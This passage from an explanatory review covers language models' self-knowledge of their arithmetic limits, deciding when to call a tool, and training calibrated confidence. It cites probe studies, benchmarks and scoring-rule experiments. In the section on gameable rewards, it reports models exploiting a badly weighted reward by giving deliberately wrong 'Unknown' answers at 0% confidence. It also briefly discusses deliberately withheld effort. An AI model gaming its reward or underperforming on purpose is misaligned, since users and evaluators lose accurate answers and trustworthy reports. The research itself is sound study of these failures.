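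Several of OpenAI's examples concern tasks that a model can do only in part. In one, a user asks for an MD5 hash, a string of characters that a program calculates from a piece of text. A model could give the hash of "hello", which is widespread online and easy to memorise, but for "gremlin" it should recommend a dedicated program. In another, a user asks for the solution to a difficult maths problem. OpenAI treated a confident wrong solution as a violation and also objected to a model declaring the problem too hard without trying. It considered making an attempt and then admitting failure only a minor fault.

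OpenAI told models that when they lacked confidence, they should use a tool, hedge, or explain that they couldn't give a confident answer. If a calculation was likely to go wrong, they were to check the result or compare different methods. OpenAI did not require them to use a tool for every computation.

The 2025 advice was less helpful when a program would read the output, because the model was to return exactly what the developer had asked for, in the requested format. A model asked for "just the number" would have had nowhere to express doubt, so the program could use a wrong answer without any warning. A developer could avoid this by including a field for confidence or for a missing answer.

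It is uncertain how much of this detailed advice still applies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". But OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance, so the preference for words over percentages may have been dropped even if the versions are similar overall.

Published rules also describe what a company wants, which may differ from what its models do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version of its Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). In March 2026, OpenAI reported that overall compliance with the earlier Spec ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Those figures cover every kind of behaviour, so they don't show how well the models expressed doubt about calculations.

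*Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to be "calibrated", which includes admitting uncertainty when relevant and not expressing more or less confidence than it has. It also warns against "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people. By the same reasoning, a model that can reliably add two short numbers shouldn't hedge its answer just to protect itself.

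Anthropic wants Claude to be open about any part of a task it isn't helping with, instead of giving a worse answer and implying that it's Claude's best. This guidance covers deliberately holding back, but a model can also sincerely report high confidence in a wrong answer. So besides being honest, the model needs its confidence to match its accuracy. Anthropic's guidance on honesty sets no numerical threshold for answering, so Claude has to judge whether to hedge, abstain or use a tool.

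### Should a model always use a tool for computation?

One view is that a language model should never do a calculation without a calculator if one is available. Calculators are exact and use little compute, while a model can fail on unexpected problems, as GPT-5.2 did on 127 × 82. A fixed rule is also easy to check, because any calculation without a tool call breaks it.

The opposing view is that a model should decide case by case whether to call a tool. Calling one for 2 + 2 wastes time and money. A model that depends on a tool may also be unable to respond well when the tool is unavailable.

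At *t* = 0.9, the invented model scores 850 if it uses the tool for everything and 890 if it uses the tool only for long sums. Judging each case therefore gains just 40 points, even with perfect judgement. Each long sum that the model answers without the tool lowers the score by 8.85 points on average, so five such mistakes among the 200 long sums would eliminate the gain.

A smaller penalty for calling the tool strengthens the case for the fixed rule. If the penalty is 0.005 points per call instead of 0.05, the advantage of perfect judgement falls to 4 points, and a single mistake eliminates it. The rule is less attractive when the model is more accurate. If the invented model got 99.9% of short sums right, the advantage of perfect judgement at the original penalty would be 112 points, and it would take 13 mistakes on long sums to lose it.

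These figures support using a tool by default when a dependable one is available, calls use few resources and errors have serious consequences. A developer could still avoid the most wasteful calls by setting a cut-off in advance. For example, the developer could let the model add numbers of up to three digits and send longer ones to a calculator. The model would not have to judge its own ability, but someone would first have to test it on numbers up to the cut-off. This is practical for addition because a program can count digits.

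The case for always using a tool is also strong for dates in less familiar calendars. In the SPAN tests, GPT-4o did far better with a calendar converter than any model did without one. With a gap that large, a model would rarely gain by answering directly.

Even a strict rule leaves the model with decisions to make. It has to detect that a request involves a computation, which may not be obvious when someone asks for a letter ending a lease 90 days from today. It also has to choose the right formula and units before using the calculator. If the tool fails, the model has to estimate whether it can do the calculation without it.

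## Can a model tell that it is past its limit, and does it act on that?

A model needs some estimate of its own chance of being right to choose well between answering, abstaining and calling a tool. The obvious way to get this estimate is to ask the model. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks.

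Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most still tended to give higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve, and so distinguished them from the others better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Extended reasoning was turned off because a model could otherwise solve a task in its hidden reasoning and then assess a finished answer instead of predicting whether it would succeed.

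In a second experiment, models had to act on their estimates. Each model was offered nine contracts in a row and saw the results of its earlier attempts. A contract paid $1 if the model solved the task and took away $1 if it failed, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5 in the scoring system of the last section. Each contract had an even chance of being one the model could fulfil, so on average a model that accepted everything would break even, and one with perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

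GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates and earned roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer contracts as it went on, about half of them by the fifth, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, which helps a model that starts out overconfident, but no better at picking out the tasks it could do.

In this setting, all the models made roughly rational decisions given the probabilities they stated. They accepted bad contracts because those probabilities were too high.

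Models did not reliably get better at estimating their chances of success as they got further into a task. Barkan and colleagues also gave ten models 499 software-repair tasks that needed many tool calls, and asked for a new estimate after each call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models that used extended reasoning did no better than the others. A long calculation might go differently from these programming tasks, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model can judge its chances better halfway through one than at the start.

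### Ratings and track records

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) found only a weak relationship between models' difficulty ratings and their accuracy, even though a model might find it easier to rate a question's difficulty than to give a probability. The study had 38 models rate 60 graduate economics problems from 1 to 10 without solving them, and the correlation between ratings and accuracy was −0.185. The models got 67% right in the group of problems they rated easiest, 68% and 59% in the next two groups, and 38% in the group they rated hardest.

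Ratings like these can support a crude decision at *t* = 0.5, where a model should decline the hardest-rated group and answer the rest. They don't help at *t* = 0.9, because no group comes close to 90% accuracy and the ratings barely separate the easier groups from each other.

A model could in principle learn its limits from experience. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could estimate their own accuracy in each of 20 academic subjects from a record of past questions. Each record covered a 50-question session with feedback from a simulated user, who was an expert in only three subjects and might let wrong answers pass in the others.

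Before seeing any record, 11 of the 18 models underestimated their accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 93% of the questions correctly but underestimated its accuracy by about 68 points on average. Language models are therefore not always overconfident, and a correction that improves the estimates for one model or type of question could worsen them for another.

Fifteen of the 18 models made less accurate estimates when they read the record. GLM-5's average error rose from about 10 points to 43. Part of the reason was that some feedback was missing or wrong. In a separate test with correct feedback on every answer, GPT-5.5's estimates were off by about 1 point, while those of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B were still off by about 17.

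Yin and colleagues also tried statistical methods that estimated accuracy in each subject from the same feedback. For 14 of the 18 models, a single overall average applied to every subject was closer to the true accuracy than these estimates were. But that average, like the invented model's constant 81%, doesn't show where a model is weak. Accuracy on four questions per subject predicted accuracy on the next four better than the overall average did in only two of six set-ups. Four questions is a very small sample, so a longer record might predict better.

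When the prompt gave the models their true accuracy figures, all 18 could repeat them exactly. For arithmetic, this is a reason to have a tester measure a model's accuracy profile and put it in the model's instructions, rather than leave the model to infer it from conversations. The experiment did not test whether a model would then act on the figures.

### Reading a model's activations

If a model states a poor estimate of its limit, this could mean that the network contains no information about the limit, or that it contains the information but the output doesn't reflect it. Researchers use probes to look for this information inside the network.

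Training a probe takes four steps:

1. Run the model on many questions and record whether it gets each one right.
2. Save its activations at a fixed point, usually the last token of the question, before it has written anything. These form a list of thousands of numbers, *h*.
3. Find a list of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, for which the formula below best matches the recorded failures.
4. Test the formula on new questions.

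P(failure) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *w*·*h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. The model does not change. Some probes use a small neural network instead of this formula.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, applied the technique to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They used 800 sums of two three-digit numbers, selected so that the model got half of them right. They looked only at the first digit of each answer, where the model made most of its errors. They trained on 70% of the sums and tested on the rest.

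The team trained some probes to read the digit that the model was about to write, and others to read the correct digit. In the network's last layers, the better probes of each kind were more than 90% accurate. The team could then predict an error whenever the two readings disagreed. Most versions of this error detector were right more than 90% of the time, and some came close to 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

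Surprisingly, a probe can read the correct digit when the model is about to write a wrong one. The probe may be adding the two numbers itself. Sun and colleagues tested this at an early layer, where probes could already read the digits of both numbers with 88 to 100% accuracy. A probe that could add should have found the total there too, but probes found it only in much later layers. The team concludes that the later layers probably hold partial, noisy information about the result, which would fit the noisy carries described earlier.

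Without further training, the detectors also judged about 85% of steps correctly in simple word problems, where the model wrote out each addition as a step. In another test, a detector flagged 200 of 685 steps, and 178 of the flagged steps were wrong. Telling the model to redo the flagged steps fixed at most 12% of those errors, though most wordings of the instruction left all the correct steps intact. Flagging a step is evidently not enough for a small model to correct it, so it would be better to use the warning to call a calculator.

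An error detector that is right 90% of the time on balanced data can be much less useful on easy sums. Suppose a model gets 990 of 1,000 short sums right, and the detector is 90% accurate on both right and wrong answers. It catches nine of the ten errors but also flags 99 correct answers, so about 92% of its warnings are false alarms. Where the model fails half the time, only 10% of the warnings would be false alarms.

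### Predicting the need for a tool

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* uses a probe to predict whether a model needs a tool. Its benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 task environments. Fifteen need at most one main operation, and three need several dependent steps. Some environments test calculation, some test factual knowledge, and others test whether a model can follow a procedure, such as working out a program's output without running it. Each environment has three levels of difficulty. The table gives examples from the calculator and date environments, along with the average accuracy of six open models without tools across all 18 environments.

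| Level | Calculator | Dates | Accuracy without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 + 20 | Days between 3 and 18 January | 69.4% |
| Medium | (810 × 87) − 85 + 178 | Days between 25 February and 10 March 2024 | 54.4% |
| Hard | 39,006,255,142 × 342,002,902,703 − 702,386,298 | Weekday of 15 August 2027 | 15.5% |

The models were Qwen3 in four sizes, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They overused tools when tools were available. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks.

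Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" made little difference. Telling Qwen3-4B that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly cut its calls from 2,118 to 484 on 2,250 tasks, but its accuracy fell from 89% to about 71%. It skipped calls it needed as well as ones it didn't, and each call skipped on a hard task reduced accuracy about two and a half times as much as one skipped on an easy task.

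Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool helped on some easy tasks but still suppressed useful calls on hard ones. It failed completely with the Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B wrote that it would call a tool but almost never produced a valid call, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. Because the model failed to carry out its decisions, we can't infer much from this drop about whether those decisions were sound.

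The researchers then trained a probe for each model to predict, from its activations at the end of the prompt, whether a task required a tool. To get the labels, they had the model attempt 900 tasks without tools and marked a tool as necessary if the model failed. On new tasks, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. Probes trained on only 90 examples still reached at least 0.81.

Their method, Probe-and-Prefill, uses this signal to choose how the model's response begins. As the model reads the question, the probe estimates the probability that the model needs a tool. If the estimate is below a threshold, software starts the response with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts the response with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there and can still do the opposite. The probe adds less than a thousandth of a second.

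With the threshold at 0.5, the six models made 38% fewer calls on average and lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, calls fell from 2,118 to 1,309 and accuracy from 89.2% to 88.5%. At about 0.76 calls per task, the same model scored 90.4% when the researchers used the probe to choose the opening sentence and 87.1% when they used the model's own yes-or-no judgement.

Results for individual models varied widely around the average. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points of accuracy with the probe. Simply instructing it to use tools sparingly worked better, cutting its calls by 23% and raising its accuracy by about two points. Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2 points with the probe, but it behaved almost the same at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so the probe's scores for individual questions can't explain much of the gain. The best evidence for the method comes from the four Qwen models, whose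 accuracy changes ranged from −4 to +0.1 points.

A threshold of 0.5 is also too lenient for many uses, because it lets a model answer directly whenever success looks more likely than failure. In the last section, a user with *t* = 0.9 and a reliable tool needed a 98.5% chance of success before a direct answer was worthwhile, which would mean a threshold of 0.015 if the probe's probabilities were calibrated. The lowest threshold in the experiments was 0.1, at which Qwen3-4B made slightly more tool calls than it did by default and its accuracy rose to 91.1%. For a demanding user, then, a probe may be worth having because it prevents errors, even if it doesn't reduce the number of calls.

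### Between recognition and action

A model can get a question right once by luck, so a single attempt is a rough test of whether it needs a tool. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, had each model answer every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model got any of the ten wrong. This standard is fairly strict, because a model that is right 90% of the time on a question would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. It would need to be right about 93% of the time to have an even chance of passing.

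The team then gave the models a calculator and recorded whether they used it on 4,000 arithmetic problems. These ranged from sums such as 21 + 59 to products of three-digit numbers and chains of up to 39 terms. The table divides the problems into four groups, according to whether the model needed the calculator and whether it used it. The last column adds the calls that a model needed but didn't make to those it made but didn't need.

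| Model | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.0% | 3.5% | 38.2% | 47.4% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.3% | 14.5% | 12.0% | 67.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5% | 30.1% | 8.4% | 51.1% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 32.9% | 54.0% |

The mismatch rate counts unnecessary calls and missed calls equally, which few users would. Qwen3-4B has the lowest rate, but it called the calculator on only 30% of the problems where it needed one. Qwen3-8B did so on 76%, and most of its mismatches were unnecessary calls. Anyone who cares more about avoiding wrong answers than avoiding unnecessary calls would prefer Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator more often on problems it could solve reliably (31%) than on those it couldn't (25%).

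On a set of factual questions with a search engine as the tool, mismatch rates ranged from 30.8% to 41.8%. Qwen3-8B overused the calculator but underused the search engine, so a general instruction to call tools more or less often would help it on one task and hurt it on the other.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether these mismatches arose because the models failed to recognise that they needed a tool or because they failed to act on it. They trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Both worked on arithmetic. In most mismatches, the first probe correctly predicted whether Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B needed a tool, but the model did the opposite. In many of these cases the probe gave a probability close to 0 or 1, so uncertainty does not explain them.

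The weights of the two probes suggest how this could happen. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and changing the activations along that direction changes the probe's reading. If the two directions were the same, a change that strengthened the sign that the model needed a tool would also strengthen the sign that it was about to call one. In the middle layers of the Qwen models, the directions partly lined up on arithmetic. In the last layers, just before the model chose its first word, they were almost at right angles, so one reading could change with hardly any effect on the other. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

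There is stronger evidence that the models use the action signal than that they use the necessity signal. When the team pushed the activations of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B along the action direction, they reversed at least 94% of the mistaken choices on arithmetic. They did not try this with the necessity direction, reasoning that nothing in the output directly shows what a model recognises. They acknowledge that the evidence for that probe is only correlational.

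The team trained the necessity probe on the correct labels, so it will tend to be right whenever the activations contain any usable clue, whether or not the model uses that clue. This weakens the claim that models recognise their limits and fail to act. Treating the probe's reading as the model's own recognition almost guarantees that most of the errors will be attributed to the step from recognition to action. It is safer to conclude that the activations contain information that would improve the decision, and that the model makes little use of it.

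When asked whether they needed a tool for arithmetic problems, the four models gave yes-or-no answers that correlated only weakly with their real need (0.07 to 0.23, while the probes often exceeded 0.4). The models usually did what they had said, contradicting themselves on only 2 to 20% of the problems. The weak point was the stated estimate, as it was with the contracts that Barkan and colleagues offered. Asking the question also changed what the models did. Qwen3-8B reversed its decision about whether to use the calculator on 49% of the problems, so its behaviour when asked is a poor guide to its usual behaviour.

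The team also used the necessity probe to control the models' tool calls, forcing a call when the probe predicted that one was necessary and blocking it otherwise. On new arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B's mismatch rate fell from 37.8% to 14.8%, and Qwen3-8B's from 41.6% to 9.4%. Llama's result is more impressive because Qwen3-8B needed the calculator on only about 14% of problems, so taking it away would have reduced its mismatch rate to about 14%.

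### Self-knowledge or hard-looking questions?

A probe could predict failure without detecting anything about the model's own ability. Activations at the end of a question contain information about the question itself, including how long its numbers are. Long numbers are harder for nearly every model, so a probe that used only their length would often be right.

The easy calculator questions in When2Tool use numbers up to 40, the medium ones use numbers from 80 to 900, and the hard ones use numbers in the billions and above. A program could sort them into the three levels by their largest number, without doing any arithmetic or knowing which model would answer. The predictor in the 2026 study by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues reached an average AUROC of about 0.84 from ratings of the questions alone. That figure is not directly comparable with the probes' 0.89 to 0.96, because the questions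 were different, but it shows that a high score doesn't require self-knowledge.

Cheng and colleagues' results fit this objection. Their probes could more easily detect the need for a tool in arithmetic than in factual questions. They suggest this is because a hard calculation usually looks hard, while a question about an obscure fact can be short and ordinary.

The distinction matters little to a developer who only wants to send long sums to a calculator, and a digit counter would take fewer resources than a probe. It matters for questions that look no harder than similar ones, such as 127 × 82 for GPT-5.2 or the dates in February 2100 that a false leap-year rule gets wrong, because a probe that responded to how hard a question looks would miss them.

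The studies ran several controls, which rule out some simple explanations but not this one.

Sun and colleagues used only three-digit numbers in their main experiment, so their probes could not have relied on length. This is the strongest control in the group. However, the sums still differed in other visible ways, such as whether the tens digits added up to nearly 10. The test at the early layer shows that a probe couldn't simply add the numbers, but the probe may still have used such features.

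Both studies of tool use based their labels on what each model could do, which matters because the models differed widely. Without tools, Qwen3-1.7B solved 37% of the easy When2Tool tasks and Qwen3-32B solved 83%. But a probe could still fit each model's results by detecting the same apparent difficulty in every model and applying a different cut-off to each, much as a developer might send sums of more than three digits to a calculator for one model and more than ten for another.

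**Tasks of similar difficulty.** Within the medium level of When2Tool, the probes still had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.91, so they did more than distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. But that level mixes 15 types of task, including element symbols that many models know and cryptographic hashes that hardly any can compute. A probe could therefore do well by recognising the type of task.

**New types of task.** Probes trained on three of the five environments in each category scored close to probes trained on every environment when both were tested on all five. A probe that tracks apparent difficulty could also carry over to new tasks, because large numbers can make a statistics question look hard as well as a multiplication.

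**A probe trained on difficulty.** The most direct control in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* was a second probe for Qwen3-4B, trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At one threshold, accuracy was 82.2% with this probe, at 0.469 tool calls per task, and 84.8% with the original probe, at slightly fewer calls. At other thresholds, the two probes made different trade-offs between accuracy and calls, and neither was clearly better. The difficulty probe was also trained on 600 examples rather than 900, with none from the medium level. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison does not show that the original probe is independent of surface cues.

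A sharper test would compare the probe with a predictor that uses only the text. For addition, it could use the number of digits, the number of carries and the number of columns that add up to 9 or 10. Both should be trained on the same model's successes and failures, so that the predictor can find the same cut-offs as the probe. Any advantage the probe still had would have to come from something less obvious than those features.

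A stronger test would compare two models, A and B, that have similar overall accuracy but fail on different questions. A researcher could train two probes to predict A's failures, one from A's activations and one from B's. If both probes did equally well, the useful information would be about the question, since B's activations contain nothing about A. If the probe on A's activations did clearly better, especially on questions that only one of the models could answer, that would be evidence of information specific to A.

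Researchers can also separate how hard a question looks from how hard it is. Multiplying 4,000,000,000 by 3,000,000,000 is easy despite the long numbers, while a strong model has got 127 × 82 wrong. A probe that detects length would trigger a tool call on the first problem instead of the second.

Akimitsu tested models' stated ratings this way by adding an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, to each of the economics problems without changing the answer. Accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points, so ratings that reflected the models' real chance of success should have marked the altered problems as harder. Instead, the models rated them about 0.2 points easier on the ten-point scale, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Training a probe on the original problems and testing it on the altered ones would show whether a model's activations reflect the drop in accuracy that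 its ratings did not.

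## How can stated confidence be trained to follow the boundary?

Developers can train a model to state a confidence that matches its accuracy. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) describe an early attempt with GPT-3, which made many mistakes even on short sums. They built CalibratedMath, a set of 21 kinds of arithmetic question, divided into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format.

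For each sub-task involving addition or subtraction, the team asked GPT-3 100 questions and recorded the share it got right. They then fine-tuned the model (continued its training on new examples) to state that share as its confidence. If GPT-3 got 61 of the 100 right, all 100 answers were labeled 61%. This produced about 10,000 examples. The answers stayed fixed, so only the confidence could improve.

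The team then tested the model on two sets of questions unlike those in training. One set had questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3 was more accurate on these, with a median accuracy of 65% across sub-tasks, compared with 21% on the training questions. The other set used multiplication and division. The table shows the squared error of the model's confidence (the Brier score multiplied by 100), so lower is better.

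| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 trained to state a percentage | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| The same percentage for every question | 34.1 | 15.3 |
| The probability untrained GPT-3 gave its answer | 37.4 | 10.4 |

The constant percentage was chosen to score best on the training questions, so it was much too low for the easier set. Stating 50% every time would have scored 25 on any set, so 22.0 is a smaller improvement than the comparison with 34.1 suggests. On multiplication and division, the trained confidence was no better than a constant, and the untrained probabilities were better than both.

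A model could get results like these just by stating less confidence for longer numbers. To check, Lin and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the same labels, using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. They compared it with a version of GPT-3 that chose from five confidence levels instead of giving a percentage. GPT-3's error was clearly lower on multiplication and division (12.7 against 17.7) but barely lower on the other set (29.0 against 29.7). The size of the numbers alone doesn't explain the multiplication and division result, but the result on the other set is weak evidence that GPT-3 used anything more.

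### How finely to divide the range

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can be wrong for individual questions. The label for 10 × 10 = 100 could be low confidence because GPT-3 got most products of two-digit numbers wrong. After about 2,700 training examples, the stated confidence kept moving closer to each group's average accuracy but no closer to whether each answer was right, so the team stopped there.

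Group labels can blur a boundary. Suppose the invented model's requests are spread evenly over sums of 1 to 20 digits, and it gets 99% right up to 16 digits and 10% right beyond that. The table shows the labels that different groupings would produce.

| Grouping | 1–10 digits | 11–15 digits | 16 digits | 17–20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Two groups of ten lengths | 99% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
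| Four groups of five lengths | 99% | 99% | 28% | 28% |
| One group per length | 99% | 99% | 99% | 10% |

With two groups, a user who needs 90% accuracy would lose every answer to sums of 11 to 16 digits, although the model gets 99% of them right. A user who needs only 50% accuracy would accept answers to sums of 17 to 20 digits, of which the model gets 10% right.

Finer groups need more questions. The typical error in a measured accuracy is

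√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the true accuracy and *n* the number of questions. With 400 questions in all, two groups get 200 each, and twenty groups get 20 each. If the true accuracy is 50%, the typical error is about 3.5 points with 200 questions and 11 points with 20. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. High accuracies are especially hard to pin down, because a model that is right 99% of the time would answer all 20 correctly about 82% of the time and get a label of 100%.

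A program can generate as many sums as a developer can run, but grouping them by length or year misses failures that follow another pattern, such as the ten dates in February 2100 that a false leap-year rule gets wrong. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) describes a method that uses a decision tree, which splits questions step by step according to their features, to find groups where confidence and accuracy disagree. The method then corrects each group separately. In one test, an ordinary correction of the average improved the Brier score but made the hidden mismatches within the data worse.

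The smallest possible group is a single answer, labeled 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a suitable scoring rule, these labels are enough to teach a model to state intermediate confidences such as "70%".

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right, and the model states a confidence *q*. The Brier score is (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong. Its expected value is

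*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on *q*. The term before it is 0 when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the model gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the true probability. For a long sum that the invented model has a 10% chance of getting right, the expected penalty is 0.09 if it states 10% and about 0.88 if it states 99%.

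Some other natural penalties don't have this property. For example, the absolute difference between the confidence and the outcome has an expected value of *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*), which falls as *q* rises whenever *p* is above one half. A model with a 70% chance of being right would therefore minimize its expected penalty by claiming 100% confidence.

The Brier score also removes the need to choose groups by hand. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between ten questions and gets seven of them right. Stating 70% confidence for each gives the lowest total penalty. If the model can tell the questions apart, it can lower the penalty further by stating different figures.

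### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence together

On its own, the Brier score has a loophole. A model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a reward for being right. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Their reward is

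*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When the model states its true chance of being right, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and be honest about its chances.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, once on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs (HotpotQA) and once on maths problems. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped into bands by confidence.

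| Training and test questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | Usual | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 |
| | With Brier score | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | Usual | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
| | With Brier score | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |
| Maths, tested on maths | Usual | 72.9% | 26 points | 0.47 |
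| | With Brier score | 72.7% | 10 points | 0.67 |
| Maths, tested on five other datasets | Usual | 52.5% | 49 points | 0.52 |
| | With Brier score | 50.9% | 25 points | 0.60 |

The new reward greatly improved calibration with little change in accuracy. But on unfamiliar datasets, stated confidence still differed from accuracy by an average of 21 to 25 points, which is too much for anyone who wants to accept only answers with confidence above 90%. On those datasets, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

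On maths, a separate model trained to judge the answers was better at telling right from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.78. Its AUROC fell to 0.55 on other datasets, and using it required running a second large model. Damani and colleagues matched the 0.78 by first training their model on 500 examples of written reasoning about uncertainty, but that version's accuracy on the other datasets was 43.8%, below the original model's 47.8%.

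Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. On HotpotQA, prompting the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the Brier score in its reward had an error of 9 points without that analysis and 3 points with it.

### Rewards that a model can game

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest model's expected reward is

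*p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1)

This is negative whenever *p* is below one half. On a long sum, the invented model would average −0.08 for an honest attempt but 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The problem is worse with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. If it replaces the Brier score at single weight, the deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below about 65%.

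Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models learn to exploit this. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs missing.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
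| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When trained with the double Brier score, the model answered about a sixth fewer easy questions correctly and less than half as many hard ones. Some models that gamed their reward answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Measuring calibration alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

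A gameable reward can also look harmless on some datasets. The double Brier score barely changed accuracy on one set of maths problems, but reduced it to almost nothing at every level of difficulty on another.

Tan and colleagues also prove that every safe reward, apart from a possible fixed bonus for being right, is a weighted average of the scores for answering or abstaining across users with different thresholds *t*. As before, *t* is the accuracy below which a model should not answer. For the single Brier score, the weight on each threshold is 2(1 − *t*), so only 1% of the weight falls on thresholds above 0.9. The reward therefore does little to separate 90% from 99%, and a model that states 99% when the true figure is 90% loses only 0.0081 points.

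One of the team's alternatives weights all thresholds equally, which puts 10% of the weight above 0.9. It produced well-calibrated confidence on one set of maths problems. But on another set, accuracy on the easiest problems was 33%, compared with 53% with the correctness reward. In theory the model gained nothing by answering wrongly, but a proof about the best strategy does not guarantee that training will find it.

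### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model that reasons in writing can state its confidence before it starts or after it has an answer. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that these two estimates need different training labels. Before reasoning, the model has only the question, so the label should be its success rate over several attempts at that question. Once the model has an answer, the label should be whether that answer is right.

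The team trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state both. On maths problems like those in training, the smaller model's final confidence had a calibration error of 2.8 points, compared with 5.9 for the best method that used a single estimate. Swapping the two labels hardly mattered for that model on those problems, but it increased both models' calibration error on three unfamiliar datasets. Even with the right labels, the error was 30 to 40 points on obscure factual questions, and the models got only about 5% of these right.

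A low calibration error is not enough. In one of the methods compared, the 30-billion-parameter model was trained to state its confidence only before answering. Its calibration error was just 2.3 points, but its AUROC was 0.51 because it had learned to state nearly the same figure for every question, like the invented model's constant 81%.

CALIBER's early estimates also tended to collapse in this way. All attempts at a question share one label, so if the stated confidence barely varies between attempts, its reward barely varies either, and the other rewards dominate training. The team avoided this by first training the early estimate alone. The main results cover only the final estimate, so they don't show how useful the early one would be for deciding whether to call a tool.

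### What the training teaches

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, offer an explanation of why trained confidence works less well on unfamiliar questions. The researchers trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the right option. The correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.04 when the untrained models stated their confidence in words, and 0.73 when the researchers used a probe to read it from the trained models.

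Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy on arithmetic questions that closely resembled those in training. On medical topics absent from its training, its predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94), meaning how strongly it favours one option, whether or not that option is right, than with its accuracy (0.81). The predictions of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency when the models were tested on medicine and science.

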